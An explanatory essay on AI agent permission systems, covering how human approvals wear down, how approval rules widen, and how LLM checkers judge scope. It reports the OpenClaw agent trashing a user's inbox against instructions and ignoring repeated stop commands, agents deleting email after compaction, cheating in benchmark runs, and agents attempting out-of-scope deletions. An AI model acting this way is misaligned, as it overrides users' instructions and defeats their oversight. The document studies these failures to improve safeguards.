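Let q(s) be 1 if she would approve payment in situation s, and let c(s) be 1 if the routine pays in that situation. The routine never pays against her wishes if q(s) = 1 wherever c(s) = 1. Twenty approvals show that q was 1 in twenty situations. While the agent keeps asking, her answers prevent unwanted payments in other situations, assuming she reads what she approves. Once it stops asking, only the routine's conditions for paying can prevent them. If those conditions are stricter than hers, the agent occasionally asks her an unnecessary question, but if they are looser, the firm makes a payment she would have refused.

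Soar's standard of correctness wouldn't catch a learned rule whose conditions are too loose, because it compares the rule only with the agent's own reasoning, which here was "she said yes, so pay". Backtracing, which finds the rule's conditions by tracing that reasoning backward, stops at her yes and can't include her reasons for it, because she never told the agent what they were.

The agent can't take over checks on things it can't observe, such as the goods in the stockroom, so part of the approval has to stay. The agent could compare the amount and the account itself and ask her only whether the goods have arrived.

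An over-general rule also makes the agent less likely to ask for help. Huffman and Laird describe some earlier learning systems in which an expert verified every step, which is thorough but laborious. Instructo-Soar asks only when it reaches an impasse, so it needs less help as it learns. This works if unfamiliar cases cause an impasse. But if a payment rule doesn't mention the account number, a change in that number won't cause one, and the agent will pay without asking.

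### Can a language model judge each case afresh?

The comparison between chunks and skills faces a serious objection. A chunk fires as soon as its conditions match, whereas a language model that loads a skill rereads it together with the new invoice and can detect something odd that the skill doesn't mention. The model can also use general knowledge about fraud that no Soar agent had. On this view, a missing condition matters much less in a skill than in a chunk, because the model still evaluates each case.

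This is right for many routines. It applies best when the skill is written in plain English, the model decides on each action itself and can see the relevant facts, and the danger is familiar. A new account number on an invoice is such a case, and a capable model may well stop and ask about it without a written rule.

The permission half of a routine is a saved rule that only matches commands against a pattern. The model can still decide not to attempt an action, but if it attempts one that matches, the rule lets the action through without a prompt.

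Code is another exception, because a script that pays every invoice in a folder runs as written once the model starts it, much like a chunk. The model could still catch a problem by looking at each invoice beforehand, but such a script is usually meant to avoid that work.

Rereading also can't reveal a reason the agent was never given, such as something only the bookkeeper knows about this supplier. Finally, the model can reread only what is still available to it, which in a long session may not include the person's instructions.

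### The agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted email from her inbox without permission. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She told it to stop three times in about three minutes, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

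Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue lost her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of messages. Both report that the same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that this success had made her overconfident.

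According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the program running the model typically replaces the conversation so far with a summary. Her test inbox had been small, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that she had given the instruction only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a memory file, which survives compaction.

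This is probably what happened, but the published accounts don't confirm it, because none of them includes the summary. Yue had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she hadn't worked out whether she had missed any. When she confronted the agent afterwards, it admitted that it had violated her instruction. This is weak evidence of what it had available earlier, because her question reminded it of the instruction. The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages telling it to stop.

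An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox, tools for reading and deleting email, and nearly the same instruction. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the program compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30.

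The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). So losing the instruction made unapproved deletion much more common, though most sessions without it still caused no harm.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. One likely reason is that a summary can also change the task. In one session they describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary changed the task to deleting promotional email and spam. An agent that rereads its instructions may therefore still misjudge the case because the summary it reads with them is wrong.

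Across a larger set of tests, the summaries kept about 17% of the instructions of this kind. Most of these tests used fairly small models, with instructions that the researchers had inserted into long, unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better results in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, where the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. The losses were very uneven, though:

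| What the user had specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The model can often recover the details of what it is building from its own files, but a request to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. If the summary omits that request, the agent can still continue the task, but not in the way the person wanted.

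The loss grows with each compaction, because the model writes later summaries from earlier ones. Salle and colleagues also asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the model had instructions to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Some agents cheated in these runs, but the missing rules weren't the reason, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

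None of these agents had learned a routine from repeated approvals. The evidence is narrower and shows what can happen when the condition "ask me first" disappears and no other test replaces it. It also shows that where the condition is stored matters, since an agent can reread a condition in a skill file after compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect users' constraints in a separate list and attached the list to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, and a model tested with multiple-choice questions about what to do next chose the permitted action 93 to 96% of the time.

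Even then, the condition is only text that the model may or may not follow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) uses Yue's case to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit on an agent. If the program around the agent had required approval for each deletion, a faulty summary could still have led the agent to attempt one, but the program would have blocked it until Yue approved.

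## What does a run of approvals show about what a person wants?

An approval prompt protects an inbox only if the person reads it before answering, and an agent that learns from the answers also depends on that reading. Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig, a coding agent that learns when to ask for approval, with an invented permissive developer who had approved 95% of past requests. Hedwig inferred from this rate that the developer wanted fewer check-ins, and it stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. The inference was right because the researchers had given the developer that preference. A real person with a 95% approval rate might have the same preference, or might have stopped reading the prompts.

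### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

People who use Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. However, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. We can't tell from the approval rate which explanation matters more. Suppose people refuse only bad requests, meaning those they would refuse after a proper look. The approval rate would be 97% if 3% of requests were bad and people caught all of them. It would also be 97% if 22% were bad and people caught only 13.6% of those, the rate in an experiment described below, though this second case seems far too pessimistic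 for ordinary coding.

The figure for plans shows that the same users can say no. It probably overstates their vigilance, since rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, while a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

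Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve something without a close look (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without checking them.

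These are people's own reports of their habits, but they suggest that a bookkeeper who checks every line of her accounts could still pay little attention to the prompts.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure how many bad requests people catch, researchers need to show them some that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

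Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier that checks commands in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because testers had no project of their own to lose and may have been careless. But knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. A developer whose own database is at stake might catch far more than 13.6%.

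The decline within sessions is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly and might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made that product the default. A low score for people and a high score for the classifier both supported that decision. The 89% is roughly consistent with an earlier test, in which a previous version of the classifier caught 83% of 52 real actions where an agent had overstepped. But in reporting that test, Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression." The experiment suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

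There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. The two modes can be compared only loosely, because users mostly chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions could be very different. But they show that serious actions users hadn't explicitly requested sometimes get through manual approval, even when the files are real.

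### Three weeks of warnings

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*. Studies of security warnings had found signs of it long before AI agents, but mostly within a single session. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 102 students for three weeks.

Each weekday, the students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including charging purchases to the student's credit card and deleting their photos. Before starting, the students had to pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions, and they were told in the instructions that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested any of these. The researchers secretly ran the store and made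 up the requests. A student saw about five permission screens per weekday, and over a third of these included a forbidden permission.

The screen always looked the same for 55 of the students and kept changing for the other 47, for example with different colours or animations.

| Permission screen | Forbidden requests rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
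| Kept changing | 87% | 76% |

The students still cared about the forbidden permissions. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about these permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. An agent that learned from their clicks would have concluded that many students had become comfortable with apps that could delete their photos.

Part of the decline may have come from experience, since students who installed a risky app found that nothing bad happened. But this was equally true in both groups, so the students with changing screens probably did so much better because they paid more attention.

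A smaller laboratory study in the same paper supports this explanation. Fifteen people looked at 260 images a day for five days, many of them security warnings, while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. On average, their eyes came to rest on a warning 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the last. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. In the field study, too, students were more likely to reject a forbidden request after a day or more without warnings.

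This recovery is mildly encouraging for the bookkeeper, who approves one supplier's invoices over many months rather than fifty in an afternoon. But other prompts could wear down her attention in the meantime. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. This can happen even when people know which is which. Making the warnings look different, or making people respond to them differently, reduced the effect.

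### What twenty approvals can rule out

A rough calculation shows how much the bookkeeper's twenty approvals could reveal. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that she makes each decision independently and always approves good invoices. Let d be the share of bad invoices that she catches. The probability that she approves twenty bad ones in a row is

(1 − d)²⁰

If she catches 13.6%, as the testers did, the chance that she misses all 20 is 0.864²⁰, or about 5%. If she catches 5%, as the testers did late in a session, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

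In reality, most of the invoices will be good. Let b be the share that are bad. She then says no to a given invoice with probability bd, so the probability of twenty approvals is

(1 − bd)²⁰

This makes it possible to work out how large b could be. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest value of b that would still produce twenty approvals at least 5% of the time. For a perfect reviewer, d = 1, and the bound is

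b = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty approvals from someone who never makes a mistake are therefore still compatible with about one invoice in seven being bad. A less attentive reviewer's approvals rule out even less:

| Share of bad invoices the reviewer catches | Chance of approving twenty bad ones in a row | Upper bound on the share of bad invoices after twenty approvals | Approvals needed to bring the bound down to 1% |
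|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 14% | 299 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 28% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 5% | none | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 36% | none | about 6,000 |

"None" means that even if every invoice were bad, a run of twenty approvals would happen more than 5% of the time. The bookkeeper already knows that no real firm gets only bad invoices, and the approvals add very little to what she knows. If 1% of invoices are bad and she catches 13.6% of those, her approval of an invoice lowers the chance that it is bad from 1% to about 0.87%.

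The assumption of independence probably makes the approvals look more informative than they are. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, so the result has more than one possible explanation. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of catching it, or one tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, a randomly chosen tester would approve twenty bad requests in a row 86% of the time, rather than the 5% that independence implies. The truth is probably in between, since some people are more careful than others and the same person may be distracted for a whole afternoon.

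A firm could estimate d for its own staff with a test like Anthropic's. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long people take to approve a request and how often they edit or reject one. If the bookkeeper caught ten planted errors out of ten, the firm could be 95% confident that she catches at least 74% of errors like these.

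### The cases that never came up

Even a careful reviewer's approvals are evidence only about the kinds of cases she has reviewed. The 14% bound assumes that future invoices will resemble the first twenty, so it doesn't cover an invoice with a new account number.

For the same reason, the calculation doesn't work well against someone who is trying to cheat. A fraudster could send a series of harmless requests, each sensible to approve, before the harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates other attacks, designed to cause approval fatigue or to win approval with a harmless-looking summary.

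### What people mean by yes

Some people click "allow" because they want to get on with their work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee used to worry about permissions, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

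A person may approve an action and still want the agent to ask again next time. In the survey, 22.4% said they refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. Someone like this could approve every request for a year and still object strongly if the agent stopped asking. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future.

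Their survey also gives some reason to trust approvals of risky actions more than approvals of trivial ones, since 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command, but people may well be more careful with their own machines than in a paid study.

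People also object in ways that approvals don't record. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. An agent that learned only from answers to approval prompts would miss these interruptions, which are some of the best evidence of what a person doesn't want.

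### When past answers do predict the next one

Past decisions can still be informative. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study led by a different Wu from the developer survey above, tried to predict whether people would let an assistant use their personal data. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data that the assistant wanted to share with a tool, such as bank details or travel dates, participants chose one of four answers:

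- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
- no, never share

The researchers then gave a language model some of a person's answers, along with background such as age group and attitude to privacy, and had it predict the rest. It also received suggestions based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. Its most confident predictions, which covered 25.9% of requests, were correct 94.4% of the time.

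Adding a person's answers to between one and four earlier queries raised the model's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.7%, a large improvement. Since 69% of the decisions in the data were to share, a program that always shared would have done slightly better than the model without that history, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. The improvement is good evidence that a few deliberate answers can reveal quite a lot about a person's preferences.

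The bookkeeper's approvals are less informative than these answers. She never refused a request, whereas the histories in the study included refusals, which help show what a person won't allow. Participants had also just answered questions about privacy, and each request came with a warning that the assistant might ask for data it didn't need. They were probably more attentive as a result than someone answering a prompt on a busy day.

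A more serious difference is that Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the "ask me next time" answers, which were very common. When the assistant wanted to share data with a banking tool, participants chose "always share" 24.8% of the time and "yes, but ask me next time" 50.6% of the time. About two thirds of the yeses were for one occasion only. An agent that treated every yes as a standing permission would have been wrong about most of them, and the 94.4% doesn't show whether the model could have distinguished the two kinds of yes.

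The study also counted the model as successful when it matched people's answers, even when those answers were mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that perfectly predicted the answers of Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

Some of the model's errors were on the safe side. For financial data, it would have withheld 28.3% of what people were willing to share. If an agent asked the person in these cases, the result would be some unnecessary questions. Across all kinds of data, though, the model would have shared 15.2% of what people had said never to share.

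The model was especially inaccurate for people whose answers varied across areas of life. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and smart-home devices but tended to refuse for shopping, social life or money. The model predicted only 49% of this person's answers correctly. Wu and colleagues suspect that when the model had seen mostly approvals from the first three areas, it predicted more approvals in the other three.

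## How far does an earlier approval reach?

Some people who say yes do want it to count next time, but then something has to determine what "next time" includes. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant pays invoices with a command like this:

`pay_invoice --supplier Harlow --account 4471 --amount 480`

She approves it and asks not to see such requests again. At least four saved rules would match the command she approved:

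| Saved rule | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| The exact command | This same payment, any number of times |
| `pay_invoice --supplier Harlow --account 4471 *` | Any amount to this account |
| `pay_invoice --supplier Harlow *` | Any amount to any account, if the command names this supplier |
| `pay_invoice *` | Any payment to anyone |

Her approval is consistent with all four rules, so the wording of the rule determines whether the assistant stops when the account number changes. The second rule is closest to what she wants, but it doesn't limit the amount. The first allows only paying the same bill twice, though it looks the safest. The order of the arguments also matters, because a rule that matches the beginning of a command can specify only what comes before the asterisk. If the amount came before the account, she couldn't specify the account without also specifying the amount.

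### From one command to almost any command

Existing products differ widely in how far they extend an approval. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Approvals reach slightly further in AgentScope, a framework for building agents. According to its documentation, *Permission system*, the framework drafts a rule from the current call, and if the user accepts the rule, identical calls run without a prompt from then on.

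Rules this narrow save few prompts, because an agent's calls usually vary a little, for example in a file name. Many agents apply much broader rules to tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. For these tools, "always allow" typically covers every use of the tool. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a person lets an agent search a sales folder for pricing data, and the same permission later lets it search the person's whole home directory. Some agents can tie the permission to one project, but the tool can still search anywhere while the agent is working on that project.

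A similar problem arises when a shell command rule allows an interpreter, which is a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule such as `python *` names one program but allows every Python script, including one that deletes or uploads files. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had interpreter rules that are nearly equivalent in practice.

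It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had one that allowed almost anything, and in the second, about half did. The figures also don't show how many of these people understood what they had allowed. Someone working on a disposable machine might have chosen `python *` deliberately, while someone else might only have wanted the agent to stop asking about one test script.

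Claude Code's auto mode suspends very broad approval rules, such as `python *`, because they could let commands skip its classifier. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier does. The broad rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the person leaves auto mode. This could surprise someone who follows Anthropic's advice to review actions personally during high-stakes changes to production systems. If that person switches to manual approval and still has an old `python *` rule, Python commands will run without a classifier check or a prompt.

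### Letting the person set the boundary

Li and colleagues built Conleash, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and lets the person choose how far each yes extends. It describes every call by where the data comes from (l_i), where it goes (l_o), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. Together these form a boundary:

φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩

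A new call φ falls within an approved boundary φ′ only if it is at least as narrow in every respect:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (l_i ⊑ l_i′) ∧ (l_o ⊑ l_o′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

The symbol ⊑ means "is contained in". A file is contained in its folder, and {read} is contained in {read, write}. Conleash recognises five effects, so 16 sets of effects include "read". Approval to read one file is consistent with all 16, without counting the other files it might cover.

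Suppose the agent tries to read `utils.py` in a project's library folder. Conleash lets the person approve reading only that file, everything in the folder, or everything in the project's source code. If the person chooses the folder, later reads there run without a prompt. If the agent tries to read a file elsewhere or delete one in the folder, Conleash prompts the person again. The person can then widen the boundary or refuse.

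People can also set limits that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients." Conleash tracks sensitive data as it moves between tools, so the limit still applies if the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive.

A language model describes each call by the four properties, and ordinary program logic then makes the decision. The same description therefore always gets the same answer, but the model can get the description wrong. The rules also can't express time limits, such as "allow for today", or conditions that depend on specialist knowledge. For the bookkeeper, Conleash could probably tie a permission to one account number, but not to whether the goods had arrived.

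On 984 test sequences, Conleash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a prompt or a block. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating how consent should develop under Conleash's own approach, so the test mainly shows that Conleash keeps to its boundaries.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies and found 291 calls that crossed a boundary. Conleash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and a blanket "always allow" caught none. But the researchers identified the crossings using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, while auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. They acknowledge that the two do different jobs. Some crossings were plainly worrying, such as when an agent with permission to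 work in one project deleted a folder in another, but the developers may have gladly allowed others.

About one in five of the 1,435 calls in the sessions crossed a boundary. If each of these required approval, a developer would still see many prompts and run the usual risk of approving them out of habit.

Sixteen people also tried Conleash alongside an ordinary permission menu. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary menu, and 15 of them preferred Conleash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. A careless click like this permits less with Conleash, because every option on its menu has a limit.

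### A rule that fits one case may not fit the next

*Janus* suggests that keeping to a boundary is only part of the problem. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built Janus as a test bed for comparing ways to involve people in permission decisions, and used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant, as Yan describes it, turns a single decision into a broader rule. The tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

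No design was best in every situation. Brigham and colleagues found that user input could make an agent considerably safer and that help from AI could reduce users' mental effort, but that designers have to allow for users tiring of prompts.

The two studies measure different things, so the Janus result isn't necessarily worse than Conleash's 99.4%, though it sounds less impressive. Conleash's tests check whether the program enforces a given boundary, while the Janus result concerns whether the boundary was a good one. If the bookkeeper allowed all payments to Harlow, Conleash could enforce her choice perfectly and still allow a payment to a fraudster who sent an invoice in Harlow's name. Janus used simulated users, so it can't show how often real people would choose badly.

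Michael and Roesner found that designers rarely turn a person's answers into lasting rules. Of the 21 proposed permission systems they reviewed, only three had the person judge whether an action was allowed, and two of those saved the answer and applied it to later requests. None of the 21 combined low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement that didn't depend on AI.

### What happens when the agent asks again

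Conleash responds to most crossings with another prompt, which protects the person only if they refuse the bad ones. Yan tested what people do in this position by having 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

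One group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a language model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. People in the third group set their own standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

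| | Approved every action | A model reviewed first | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for which actions people saw and in what order, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all necessary actions.

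Careless rules explain little of the overreach in this group. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Standing permissions therefore account for about a tenth of the overreach that ran. They are still risky, because people wrote very few of them and those few let through every case of overreach they covered. But the study suggests that asking the person again wouldn't solve the problem, since people in this group approved two thirds of the overreach they were prompted about.

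They also approved much more of the overreach than the people who saw every action, who approved 40%. Part of the difference could come from which prompts they saw. Someone who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never", and would then get no prompt to refuse. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of the overreach in this group still ran, even counting everything blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal.

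The study can't show why. Perhaps people who had just set their own rules felt that the important protection was already in place and looked less closely at each request. They blocked less than the other groups but didn't feel less in control.

The groups weren't completely randomised, because Yan later recruited 19 more people for the group that wrote rules, to make up the numbers. Among participants assigned at random, the gap between that group and the one that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but this comparison included only 16 people who wrote rules.

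A bigger limitation is that the study counts unrequested actions as overreach even if people didn't mind them. One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Few people seemed to mind it, since everyone in the rules group who saw that prompt approved it, as did most people in the other groups. The answers also didn't affect anyone's real money or messages. Salerno and colleagues, who studied permission decisions among software practitioners, recommend that systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user actually asked for. In Yan's simulated day, an "allow" rule for spending would cover the lounge pass as well as the airport ride, though the person requested only the ride.

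The rules people wrote for private information show how much they disliked settling a question in advance. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Every action in this category turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful. People couldn't have known this, since they wrote their rules before they saw the day's actions.

Claude Code users, by contrast, often write very broad "allow" rules. They are mostly developers with real work to finish, and many have already seen hundreds of prompts. Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts and spent about eleven minutes on the whole study. People may start out wanting an agent to ask and switch to blanket permission once they tire of answering, but neither source followed the same people long enough to show this.

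### Who decides what "delete" means?

Another problem with plain-language categories is deciding which tools belong in them. The participants didn't face this problem because the researcher had already assigned every action to a category. For a working version, Yan had a language model sort tools by their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. In a test with 120 tools, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

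The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower. But when the model sorted ten especially difficult tools ten times each, half of them didn't always get the same description of what they could do. The model also judged each tool as a whole rather than each call. It has to put a tool that can both list and delete files in one category, so a person's rule about deletion will be either too strict for listing or too loose for deleting.

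Yan proposes a middle course close to how a routine should form. If a person repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the agent could suggest a rule for that recipient only, which the person would have to confirm. Messages to anyone new would still need approval. The bookkeeper's assistant could offer to stop asking about payments to Harlow's usual account. The study didn't test this approach, which would still rely on the bookkeeper noticing if the suggested rule was too broad.

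### Limits that nobody stated

If people approve too much, another model might be better at judging whether an action is still within what they asked for. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked through 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up old files. For each task, an answer key listed every object the agent was allowed to change.

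In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

Mistakes like this were common. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions its agent attempted, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of in-scope actions. There was no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could tell the two kinds of action apart.

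However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. No one had given the checkers these limits, so they hadn't overlooked them. A person might have guessed that "stale files" meant "my stale files", but the user might equally have been cleaning up for the whole team.

More capable models didn't solve this. Yang and colleagues gave the same decisions to a stronger model from each company, and mistaken approvals rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block. That model also blocked far more legitimate actions. When checkers got more information, such as who owned each object, they blocked fewer legitimate actions but approved about as many out-of-scope ones as before. Information that a file belongs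 to a colleague gives a checker reason to block its deletion only if the checker also has information that colleagues' files are off limits.

The researchers then added a scope statement to each request, which is an explicit sentence saying which objects or actions a permission covers. For the cleanup task, it allowed the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to a user called alex and to a particular software component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

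| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with a scope statement | Legitimate actions blocked, without and with a scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ a little from those above because the checkers' decisions vary between runs. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The improvement is much larger than this variation. It also reduces both kinds of error, which is unusual because a checker that was only stricter would block more legitimate actions.

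The statements had an even bigger effect on the agents. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with scope statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because its attempts to write to its memory files were blocked.

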